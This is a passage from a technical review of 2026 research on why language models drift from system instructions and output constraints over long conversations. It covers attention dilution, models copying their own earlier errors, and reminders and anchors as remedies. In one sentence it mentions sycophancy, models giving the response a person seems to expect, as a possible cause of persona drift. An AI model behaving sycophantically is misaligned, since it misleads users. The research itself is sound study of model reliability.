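Xu and colleagues also tested instructions about tone, persona or audience, using AI judges to score compliance. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the share of tasks in which they met every requirement fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

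#### The test for length

Xu and colleagues tested for an effect of length by fitting a line to the share of models that solved each program-checked task, against the number of user messages. The slope was +0.53 percentage points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4. The true effect could be a fall of roughly two points between four and ten messages, but probably not a much larger one.

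They also found that models met a constraint from the opening message as often as one stated just before the final reply. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate the age of a constraint from the length of the conversation, because for the first constraint in every task, the number of turns since the user stated it equals the conversation's length.

### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

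Xu and colleagues note that much longer conversations may behave differently, and cite the 50-turn results as an example. For some models, the difference in length could explain the different results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 10.5 points over 49 turns, or about 0.2 per turn. At that rate it would lose little more than one point between the fourth turn and the tenth, too small a drop to show up in the slope estimate.

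But drift can also be quick. Llama 2 drifted within eight rounds, and Canaverde and colleagues found a 23-point drop by the end of the last ten-turn stretch. Adherence could also fall before the fourth turn, where Xu and colleagues had no data. *Models Recall What They Violate* reports that adherence levelled off after the second turn when models were under pressure. If that pattern is common, comparing four turns with ten would miss the fall.

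Differences between models cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, since both tested gpt-oss-120b. In one study it lost 35.5 points over 50 turns with one constraint, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent decline as constraints aged, even when they looked at each model separately.

Canaverde and colleagues scored every turn and Xu and colleagues only the last, but this also matters little, because a score for the tenth reply measures the same thing in both cases. The more important difference is that Canaverde and colleagues followed the same conversation from turn 1 to turn 50, while Xu and colleagues compared short conversations with different, longer ones. Xu and colleagues also filtered both groups. They gave a strong model eight attempts at the final reply and kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. If a long history makes a rule harder to follow,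 this filter would remove more of the long conversations, and the remaining ones would look about as easy as the short ones. The filter might therefore have hidden part of any effect of length.

The difficulty of the constraints could have hidden some of the decline too. Many of Xu and colleagues' rules are hard to follow at any point in a conversation. One asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and no model other than the two Gemini models managed it in 369 attempts. In their detailed analysis, 36% of the tasks were too hard for any of the 14 models. If a model can't follow a rule at the start, its performance on that rule can't decline as the conversation grows. The constraints in the 50-turn study were closer to what people ask for in practice, and models followed them well at first, which left much more room for a decline.

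The studies also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. The models Xu and colleagues tested read a history written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In the poem conversation, every earlier reply follows the rules, so the model has correct examples to copy. In the 50-turn study, each model wrote its own replies and reread them on the next turn. After one lapse, the history contained a bad example that nobody pointed out. A model's small error could then lead to more errors, which can't happen when someone else has written the history.

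This last difference seems the most important for applications, where the model nearly always reads its own replies. Researchers could test it directly by rerunning the 50-turn conversations with a program that checks and corrects each reply before the next turn. If the decline disappeared, the cause would be the model's own mistakes in the history rather than the length of the conversation.

### What happens when a model reads its own replies

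Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, ran a related comparison. Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent and Peking University, has 209 conversations in Chinese with 12 to 76 turns. It tests six abilities, and for three of them the researchers compared different histories with 17 models. The user's messages stayed the same in all versions. The models either wrote their own earlier replies, read replies by GPT-5.5, or saw no earlier replies at all. The table gives the average scores in per cent, with partial credit:

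| Ability | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a fact the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keeping track of values that change | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back when the conditions for acting are not met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The second row is the most relevant to drift. In one of these tasks, the user sets a subscription price at 99, lowers it to 79, raises it to 129 and then returns it to 99. Models scored about 14 points higher when their own replies were either replaced with GPT-5.5's or removed. Ye and colleagues attribute the harm from the models' own replies to summaries that kept outdated values in the history.

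Good replies can also make a constraint easier for models to find later. In one example, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, some forty turns later, asks for a list of flowers for the home. The list should leave out lilies, which are deadly to cats. GPT-5.5's replies tended to turn such a remark into an explicit requirement, for example that plants must be safe for pets, which models then found more easily.

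The effect varied a lot between models. With changing values, Kimi K2.5 in reasoning mode scored 43% with its own replies in the history and 73% with GPT-5.5's, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 88%. Each model was run only once and graded by one AI judge, and the test involved prices and cats rather than output constraints. The results still support the idea that a history written by a strong model can make weaker models look more reliable than they would be in use.

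#### Scores on the full benchmark

On all six abilities together, GPT-5.5 did best, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. With partial credit it scored 77.2%.

The part most relevant to output constraints has 35 tasks, in which the user builds up the requirements for one document over 21 to 62 turns. In one task, the user wants a government notice on food safety. The parts of the notice must have two, one, three and two blank lines between them, the title must have exactly 21 or 23 characters, and one common Chinese character may appear at most seven times. Between giving these requirements, the user chats about civil servants and quantum computing, then asks for the final version at the end. A program checks 22 to 92 requirements per task. Counting partial credit, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 87.4%, and the weakest model scored 58.4%.

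These tasks are long and have many requirements, and Ye and colleagues do not break their scores down by length, so the low rate of fully correct responses could come largely from the number of requirements. A model that met each of 50 requirements 97% of the time, independently, would meet all 50 in only 22% of its responses. The researchers also chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult for models. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often the same model would fail in an ordinary conversation.

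### Which models have been tested?

The three 2026 benchmarks cover few of the same models. The table shows the main proprietary models and Kimi K3, with a dash where a benchmark did not include the model. Each column measures something different, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Drop over 50 turns with one constraint, in points (Canaverde and colleagues) | Program-checked tasks passed, % (Xu and colleagues) | All requirements met, % (Ye and colleagues) |
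|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 39.9 |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 36.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 26.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | – | 11.8 |

None of the three studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Of the models in the table, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, has a score for each turn of a 50-turn conversation. It did best of the eleven models in the 50-turn study but came last of 22 configurations in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, where it ran without reasoning against much stronger models.

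The 50-turn results show no simple trend with model size, though the newest models may well drift less. With one constraint, the three Qwen3 models lost 12.5, 15 and 16 points, and the largest lost the most. The two gpt-oss models were within a point of each other. The differences between model families were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than size. When constraints accumulated, however, the largest Qwen3 model lost 50 points and the smallest lost 71.5.

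A developer who uses one of the untested models can get a rough answer without a benchmark by running a few dozen conversations with typical questions and the application's real system instruction. The model's own replies should stay in the history, and a program should check the format at every turn. If the failure rate is 3% at both turn 2 and turn 40, the model isn't drifting, and the failures need a different remedy.

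## Why does adherence fall while the instruction is still in view?

In 50-turn conversations, most models broke a rule more often at the end than at the start, although the rule was usually still in their context. Researchers offer two main explanations. One is that the rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. The other is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, so one lapse makes the next more likely. Either could produce the same decline in adherence, so researchers can't distinguish them just by counting broken rules. They have to change the attention or the history and observe how the replies change.

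### How attention works

Nearly all chat models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and update that list in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. A layer has several attention heads, which carry out this step side by side. When the model is about to write a token, each head does the following:

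1. It computes a *query* from the state of the latest token and a *key* from the state of every token in the context. Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token a score, *s*, which is high if the two match well.
2. It converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax. The weight of token *j* in a context of *t* tokens is αⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₜ)).
3. It adds up information from all the tokens, with each token's contribution multiplied by its weight.

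The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Li and colleagues define π(*t*) as the share of the weight on the system prompt. If the prompt is the first *m* tokens, π(*t*) = α₁ + … + αₘ.

If a head gave every token the same weight, π(*t*) would be *m*/*t*. The table shows π(*t*) for a 200-token prompt, both for this head and for one that gives each prompt token ten times the weight of any other token.

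| Tokens in the context | Prompt's share, equal weights | Prompt's share, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 9% |

If an attention head gives the prompt a fixed amount of extra weight, the prompt's share of attention falls more slowly but still falls. To keep the share constant, the extra weight would have to increase as the conversation grew.

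### What happens to the share in real conversations

Li and colleagues tracked the share π(*t*) in Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations and plotted it for one attention head. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. With equal weights, it would have fallen a little with every token, whoever wrote it.

They explain this with geometry. In a simplified transformer, the states of the tokens that the model writes stay within a narrow cone of directions, set by the tokens it started from. A user's words can point outside the cone and widen it, which leaves the prompt a smaller part of the whole. They prove that if user tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the space after somewhat more than 4*D* tokens, where *D* is the length of each internal state. For Llama 2 70B, *D* is 8,192, so this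 would take more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times the model's context window, and real messages aren't random. The theory shows how the pattern could arise, but doesn't connect it to the model breaking rules.

The measurements don't establish that connection either. Li and colleagues measured attention in the 7B model and drift in the 70B model, and they describe their finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They also found that Llama 2 7B gave more attention to the system prompt after training on human feedback than before, so the prompt's share of attention depends on training as well as length.

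#### A correlation across models

*SysBench* looked for the same link in a larger set of conversations. Its researchers collected 500 system messages from online logs, edited them, and paired each with five user turns. GPT-4o judged the replies of 16 models against human-written checklists. Later questions depended on earlier ones in 356 of the conversations, while the questions in the other 144, which the researchers call parallel, were independent of each other.

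For three open models, they averaged the system message's share of attention over all heads and layers. GLM-4-9B gave it a larger share than Llama 3.1 8B for the first three turns, and a smaller one after that. The researchers report that the models' scores followed the same order. This table shows the percentage of conversations in which a model had met every constraint up to and including each turn:

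| Turn | GLM-4-9B, dependent | Llama 3.1 8B, dependent | GLM-4-9B, parallel | Llama 3.1 8B, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The dependent conversations fit, since Llama overtakes GLM at the fourth turn. In the parallel conversations, Llama is ahead at every turn except the second. The gaps are only a few points, and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

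The scores also exaggerate drift, because one failure counts against every later turn. In parallel conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 77.8% at the first turn to 26.4% at the fifth. A model with a 77.8% chance of success at every turn would score 28.5% at the fifth, so almost all of the fall could come from the scoring method rather than from attention or history.

In one conversation that the researchers examined token by token, attention to the system message peaked at the start of each turn, so its share of attention can recover as well as fall. The share hardly changed when the same text had a user marker instead, which gives no reason to think that the system label protects a rule from dilution.

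#### Attention sinks

The share is a flawed measure of influence because trained transformers often give a lot of weight to the first token or to punctuation, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Shuyang Xiang found that sinks came to dominate the attention weights of a small trained model while carrying nothing specific to the prompt. If a sink lies inside the system prompt, π(*t*) can be high even though the model uses little information from the rule. Conversely, a head with a low share might still pass on all the necessary information from the word "JSON".

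### Giving the prompt more attention

An intervention can show more than a correlation. Li and colleagues designed one called split-softmax, which changes the weights after each head has computed them and needs no retraining:

- for tokens in the system prompt, α′ = α × π^*k* / π
- for all other tokens, α′ = α × (1 − π^*k*) / (1 − π)

The setting *k* lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. At *k* = 1 nothing changes. Suppose the prompt has a share of 0.04 and *k* is 0.5. The new share is the square root of 0.04, or 0.20. Each prompt token gets five times its old weight, and every other token gets 0.80/0.96, or about 83%, of its old weight. The weights still sum to 1, and the tokens within each group keep their proportions.

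The same setting multiplies smaller shares by more, raising a share of 0.01 tenfold to 0.10. That is still half of 0.20, so split-softmax slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

Li and colleagues tried split-softmax on Llama 2 70B with five system prompts, paired in every possible order, in 16-message conversations. The model followed its prompt better, but stronger settings lowered its score on questions they asked partway through from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the two other methods they tried. One of these repeated the system prompt. The other, classifier-free guidance, computes the next token with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. It helped a great deal in the first round but less later.

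The experiment shows that extra attention to the prompt improves adherence, but not that lost attention caused the decline. Extra attention could help even if the decline had another cause. The evidence would be stronger if split-softmax made adherence fall more slowly, with most of the improvement late in the conversation, when the prompt's share of attention is lowest. Li and colleagues found that split-softmax did better than repetition at the beginning and worse in later turns. This isn't the result one would hope for if lost attention were the cause, but it is only weak evidence against that explanation, because repetition also puts fresh copies of the prompt near the end.

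### The "no-hair" theorem

Xiang asked in October 2026 how much of its prompt a transformer keeps. By comparison, physicists say that a black hole keeps only a few properties, such as its mass, of whatever formed it.

To measure this, he ran a model twice, with two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and compared the internal states. Since the text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. The theorem puts a ceiling on that difference after *t* tokens of shared text:

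difference ≤ *C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

*P* is the length of the longer prompt, *L* is the number of layers, and *C* is a constant for the model. The logarithm grows so much more slowly than the divisor *t* that the ceiling eventually falls towards zero. This is the same dilution as before, but the formula also accounts for information that reaches the latest token indirectly, through tokens in between that have already absorbed some of the prompt.

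The proof requires attention scores to have an upper limit, which follows from the design of most current transformers. It also requires that the internal states not get close to zero where the model rescales them. Xiang checked this second condition on the texts he used but didn't prove that it always holds. The theorem doesn't cover models in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent ones.

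Even where it applies, the theorem can't explain a failure at turn 20. The constant is so large that the ceiling is a meaningful limit only for extremely long texts. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, *t* would have to be far more than ten million times the prompt's length, which is more than two billion tokens for a 200-token prompt.

Xiang's measurements in small trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families are more informative. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t* to the power −0.55 to −0.7, except in the first layers. With an exponent of −0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains when the text is ten times as long. The difference shrank at about the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated or differed by one word.

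#### What the theorem leaves out

"Conditional" in the title means that the result holds when the text after the prompt is the same in both runs. In a conversation, that text differs, because the prompt affects what the model writes and the model then reads its own words. Xiang also let small models write freely from different prompts. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only a short stretch of the output could still identify which of two languages the prompt had been in with 81% to 84% accuracy. It could no longer detect changes in detail, wording or genre.

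A rule such as "answer only in French" can persist after the prompt's direct influence fades, because every French sentence makes another French sentence likely. A rule requiring JSON could persist in the same way. A rule that has little visible effect on most replies, such as "never recommend anything over $50", would get less of this reinforcement.

### Boosts with a placebo

Xiang then cancelled the dilution directly by adding a bonus to the attention scores of prompt tokens, which grew as the text got longer. As a control, he gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for the smallest Pythia model, in the last layer measured. A higher fading rate means the prompt's trace disappears faster. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

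| Strength of the boost | Fading rate, prompt boosted | Fading rate, other text boosted | Rise in perplexity, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity, other text boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 16.1% | 10.3% |

The control makes this a better causal test than split-softmax. Boosting the wrong text also disturbed the model but did much less to preserve the prompt's trace, so dilution seems to cause the fading in these models. But this fading is a shrinking difference between internal states, and a model might need only a faint trace of "answer in French" to keep answering in French.

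To test whether behaviour changed too, Xiang told two small Qwen2.5 chat models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens in one go. With a boost of 0.5, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the 1.5-billion model it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

These are large effects, but they come from single long replies. In the eight-turn conversations with English-speaking users, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French for the whole conversation 78% of the time without a boost. Growing boosts raised this to 84% and 91%, and constant boosts of the same average size raised it to 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations in each group, the rise from 78% to 91% is a difference of four conversations. Xiang calls the differences "trends rather than significant effects".

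If rules fail because attention to them declines, a boost that grows to match the decline should work better than a constant one. The growing boost showed no clear advantage, and Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps regardless of how the boost varies over time. With so few conversations, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

As a side effect, the boosts also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model talk about the instruction itself more often. In the single long outputs, the share that did so in the second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing. Late turns in the conversations didn't show the problem.

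*DIAL* (2026) tested a method that steers a model by adjusting its internal state at every token, so it doesn't depend on attention to a prompt. When a concept was specified only once, in the first user turn, the instruction had almost no effect by turn 10, while steering preserved more of the concept. This doesn't favour either explanation, because constant steering could make up for a fading prompt or overpower a bad history. There was also less drift in versions of the method trained with earlier conversation turns in half of the examples. Training on short exchanges may therefore be part of the problem, as Li and colleagues also suspected.

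### Does the model copy its own replies?

If a model copies its own earlier replies, it could drift from the rule even if its attention to the rule stayed constant, because examples of a different format would build up in the history.

*SysBench* tested the effect of conversation history by replacing each model's earlier replies with correct ones. The models then followed their system messages better overall. Baidu's ERNIE-4, whose performance had fallen steeply, improved the most.

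But the improvement was clear only in the dependent conversations. In the parallel ones, it was about as large as the random variation at the first turn, where there was no history to replace. An effect from imitating the format of earlier replies should have appeared in both, since a badly formatted reply is an equally bad example whether or not the next question refers to it. In a dependent conversation, a correct history also gives the model the right facts to build on, which may account for much of the gain.

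#### Separating errors from length

The cleanest experiment comes from a different task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

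The researchers then replaced the models' past answers with invented ones in the same format and controlled how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model had added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't spoil a later score by arithmetic alone. Both explanations received support:

- With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. The models' own mistakes can't explain that part of the decline.
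- As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The conversation was the same length each time, so length can't explain that part.

Larger models weren't less susceptible to their own errors. Models that reason before answering were unaffected by them.

This comes close to testing output constraints, but keeping a running total isn't the same as following a format rule, and Sinha and colleagues checked that format errors weren't the main cause of failure. The result for reasoning models may also not apply to output constraints, since the gpt-oss models reason before they answer and still drifted in the 50-turn benchmark.

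#### When the user contradicts the rule

*IHDec* changed the history in conversations where users had asked for a format that conflicted with the system instruction. In one version, it replaced every earlier reply with "I understand. Let me help you with your request." In another, it used replies GPT-4o wrote to versions of the same requests without the conflicting part. Adherence rose with the neutral sentence and rose further with GPT-4o's replies.

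The neutral sentence alone is ambiguous evidence because it is usually shorter than a real answer, so it also gives the system instruction a larger share of the context. That larger share is harder to use as an explanation for the clean replies, which were full answers and worked better. They gave the model examples that broke no rule, which should help if the imitation account is correct.

The researchers also moved the system instruction to the end of the context, directly before the reply. To estimate each role's influence, they removed its text and measured how much the probabilities for the reply's first token changed. In failed replies, the user's text still had more influence than the system instruction, even though the instruction was now closer. They conclude that distance isn't the main reason for this difference. They rightly treat their measure as a proxy, since the user's text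 contains the question, and removing the question would change almost any reply.

#### The pull of an error the model has recognised

Bad examples can affect a model even on problems it could otherwise solve. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models tried each problem 50 times, with and without wrong answers in earlier assistant turns. After ten wrong answers, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a problem had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with its accuracy on the same problem without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much steadier, with a correlation of 0.73, though it was tested on a different set of problems and with two wrong answers.

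*Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, and examined cases in which the model had explicitly judged an earlier draft to be wrong. Even when that judgment was correct, gpt-oss-20b did much worse than it did with no draft. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. For some models, then, recognizing a bad reply in the history doesn't remove its influence.

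These are reasoning problems, where a wrong draft can suggest a wrong method. Copying a format is simpler, and could be easier or harder to resist. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) mentions another possible influence, sycophancy, which is models' tendency to give the response a person seems to expect. Sycophancy could make a model drop an unusual persona, but it would have less effect on a JSON rule if the user never mentions format.

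#### A case that neither account explains alone

In the 50-turn benchmark, models followed a new rule well even when it was introduced at turn 41, then quickly drifted from it. Their early adherence suggests that the tendency to imitate older replies isn't strong enough to override a new rule. The new rule was also a tiny part of a long context, so its share of the text can't by itself determine whether models follow it.

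The quick decline is also hard to explain by simple dilution. The last nine turns made the conversation only about a fifth longer, so with equal attention weights the rule's share would have fallen by less than a fifth. The result fits better with the drops that Li and colleagues saw between turns, or with a model that favours recent text. It also fits a mixed account, in which a new rule at first overrides the old examples, but their influence grows relative to the rule's as the rule gets further back in the conversation.

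An experiment could test the mixed account by running the same conversations in four versions, with earlier lapses either corrected or left in, and with attention to the rule either boosted or unchanged. If the boost helped only when the history contained lapses, attention would matter mainly because it counteracts bad examples. If it helped equally when the history had no lapses, diluted attention would be reducing adherence by itself.

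### Can the model still state the rule?

A model might break a rule because its computation no longer recovers the rule's text. If so, it should also be unable to state the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tests this by copying each conversation into two branches. In one, the model answers the user's next question. In the other, it gets a request to list all its active instructions. The branches are separate, so the request can't remind the model of the rule before it answers the question.

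Zhu and Yuan tested seven models on 125 cases each, at depths of 3 to 12 turns, and recorded 79 failures. In 70 of them (88.6%), the model stated the rule correctly in the other branch. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the figure was still 84.4% (27 of 32) without it. They conclude that when models fail to apply a rule, they can usually still recall it.

The headline figure is weaker than it looks, because a reply counted as a failure if it either broke the rule or handled the user's question badly. In a smaller audit of 70 other replies, Zhu and Yuan scored the two problems separately. Thirty replies failed the combined test, but only 13 broke the rule. The model had stated the rule in the other branch in just three of those 13 cases, which is almost the reverse of the main result.

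The ten other cases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never listed the rule in this audit, even when they were following it. One rule was to end every reply with its exact word count in brackets. Claude gave a count in its answer but, in the other branch, refused to list its instructions. A request to list instructions therefore partly measures whether a model will reveal them. Some of the paper's other figures also conflict. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's scores in the five categories average 89%, but its overall score is 98.4%.

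A later test in the same paper gives better evidence. It left out Gemini, used rules that a program could check, and ran to 50 turns. On rules about numbers, the six remaining models could state the rule in all 24 scenarios at turn 50, but they followed it in only 19 (79.2%). In all five failures, the rule required the model to count something in its own reply. Counting is hard for language models at any point in a conversation, so some of these failures might have happened at turn 1.

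Good recall doesn't rule out the attention account either. A request to list instructions closely matches the text of the rule, so the attention heads are likely to give that text a high score. A question about Saturn's moons matches it much less, so the same model could give the rule very little weight when answering that question. A correct list of instructions therefore doesn't show how much the rule influenced the reply that broke it.

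## Does repeating a constraint restore it?

Repeating a rule might help by putting it next to the latest question, even though the repetition adds no information for a model that can reproduce the rule on request and still breaks it. In 50-turn conversations, models followed a replacement rule as well at turn 41 as they had followed the original at turn 1, which suggests that restating a rule could also restore compliance. But the models had drifted again by turn 50, so a test of reminders has to cover later replies as well as the next one.

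### Repeating the whole system prompt

Li and colleagues inserted extra copies of the system prompt, which a human user would not have seen, into conversations with Llama 2 70B. Before each user message, their software added a copy with a set probability. At a probability of 0.5, an eight-round conversation would contain four extra copies on average, and at 1 it would contain eight.

The model followed its prompt more closely as the probability of repetition rose, but it did worse on general-knowledge questions. Repetition worked better than split-softmax, which increases attention to the original prompt, only in the later rounds.

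The drawback was the space the copies took up. Eight copies of a 200-token prompt would fill 39% of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, but only 0.16% of a million-token window. The test covered one old model and five system prompts, so it shows that repetition can work but not how much it would help a current model.

### What does a closing reminder add?

A one-sentence reminder uses far fewer resources. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reported that a more prominent prompt format, with a reminder at the end, restored most of the compliance that models lost when given a second task. Mittal was looking for a model equivalent of failures in prospective memory, the psychological term for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home.

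Mittal tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on 90 prompts, each combining a writing task with a rule that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. The models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. When Mittal added a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, arithmetic or an article to summarize, compliance fell to between 66.7% and 87.8%. A reminder version put the rule first, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." With this version, compliance was 90% or higher in every case, and sometimes 100%.

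However, the reminder version also left out the original writing task. In one of the original prompts, o4-mini had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great, end it with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then summarize a news article. It ended the song correctly but added the summary, which broke the rule. The reminder version included only the summary task, so the model couldn't make that mistake. Replies to prompts with a trivia question also shrank from an average of 558 tokens to 248, which left less text that could break a rule.

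A second experiment in the same paper isolates the closing sentence. Mittal gave the models one to five rules and up to three arithmetic problems, with and without the reminder at the end. A reply passed only if it met every rule:

| Model | Passed without the reminder, % | Passed with it, % | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 82.8 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5 | 79.2 | +1.7 |
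| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7 | 94.2 | +2.5 |

Each percentage comes from about 120 replies, so the largest gain amounts to seven replies. For particular combinations of rules and problems, the effect ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss, but each combination had only ten prompts, so 30 points is three replies. These figures are consistent with a small benefit or with none.

No experiment tested the heading alone. We can't calculate its effect by subtracting the closing sentence's effect, because an unknown part of the improvement came from the missing writing task. Mittal advises developers to always add a reminder when they combine format rules with complex tasks. This is easy to do, but the data don't show that the reminder itself has much effect. All the prompts were single messages, with the reminder only a few hundred tokens after the rule, so there was no drift over many turns for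 it to correct.

### The full text or a short reminder?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders in longer conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four AI judges rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms. Their averaged ratings gave a score from 0 to 54.

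The researchers compared two reminders with fixed wording. One repeated the complete persona description, about 160 words long. The other told the model, in two sentences, to remember the persona in its system prompt and continue in a way that reflected it. Some conversations got three reminders on a fixed schedule, while others got a reminder only when the score had moved far enough from its first value. For a third kind of reminder, a separate model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of.

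| Reminder | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Written for the specific drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

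Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none restored the persona. The full description slowed it modestly more than the short reminder did, by an average of 0.28 points per rating, or about 1.4 points over the five intervals in which reminders could act. This difference was statistically significant overall, but not for the strong or the moderate version of the persona separately. The short reminder had no significant effect on the moderate persona compared with no reminder.

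The specific reminder worked far better, but the same 18 symptoms were used both to tell the model what to correct and to score it. The model may have become better at matching the questionnaire without playing the student more convincingly. Part of the decline may also be natural, since a student who has already told a friend about the lost homework has no reason to mention it again.

#### How often should a reminder come?

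The software added each persona reminder to the model's input for a single reply and then removed it. With scheduled full reminders, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals that didn't. With short reminders, it fell by 0.5 points over intervals with a reminder and by 4.8 over those without. The intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast, but the effect of a reminder did wear off quickly.

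In a follow-up, the researchers sent five reminders instead of three. The average decline per interval shrank from 2.66 points to 2.40 with the short reminder, and from 2.19 to 2.12 with the full one. The gains are small, and the extra conversations came from separate runs. Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder didn't help overall either, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. Drift-triggered conversations with fixed texts typically got four or five, compared with three on the schedule.

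### An anchor that lasted

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found a much longer-lasting effect with a different persona, the reserved manner that companies train into their assistants. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat may reply that it doesn't have preferences, but after a long coding session the same model may choose Python and explain why. The researchers copied real coding sessions at various points and asked questions like this in the copies, so that the questions couldn't affect the rest of the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 (the model had drifted) to 3 (it had fully kept its assistant manner).

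Their remedy, which they call an anchor, is a seeded history of four short messages, about 78 tokens in total:

1. A user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user.
2. An assistant message acknowledges this.
3. A user message asks for a single shell command with no introduction or Markdown, and gives the task of listing the files in the current directory.
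4. An assistant message answers with the command, `ls`.

The researchers insert the anchor once, after the coding session. To find out whether its content mattered, they also wrote placebos, with the same four-message structure but unrelated instructions and examples. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text added to the session | Average score, 0–3 |
|---|---|
| The anchor's instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |
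| The anchor | 2.91 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

About 100 messages later, the anchor still outperformed the unit-conversion placebo by at least as much. Repeating the anchor every 30 messages made little difference, but a single copy already scored close to the maximum, so more copies had little room to help.

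The researchers also tried restating the session's original goal, word for word, with a request to keep working towards it. The effect faded until the model scored about the same as with no reminder. The restated goal and the anchor dealt with different things, so this doesn't show that anchors last longer than restatements in general. A coding goal contains nothing about personal preferences, while the anchor almost dictates the answer to a question about the model's favourite language. In the first row of the table, a plain restatement did as well as the anchor when it contained the relevant instructions. However, the second copy always came directly before the question, so that result doesn't show how long a restatement lasts.

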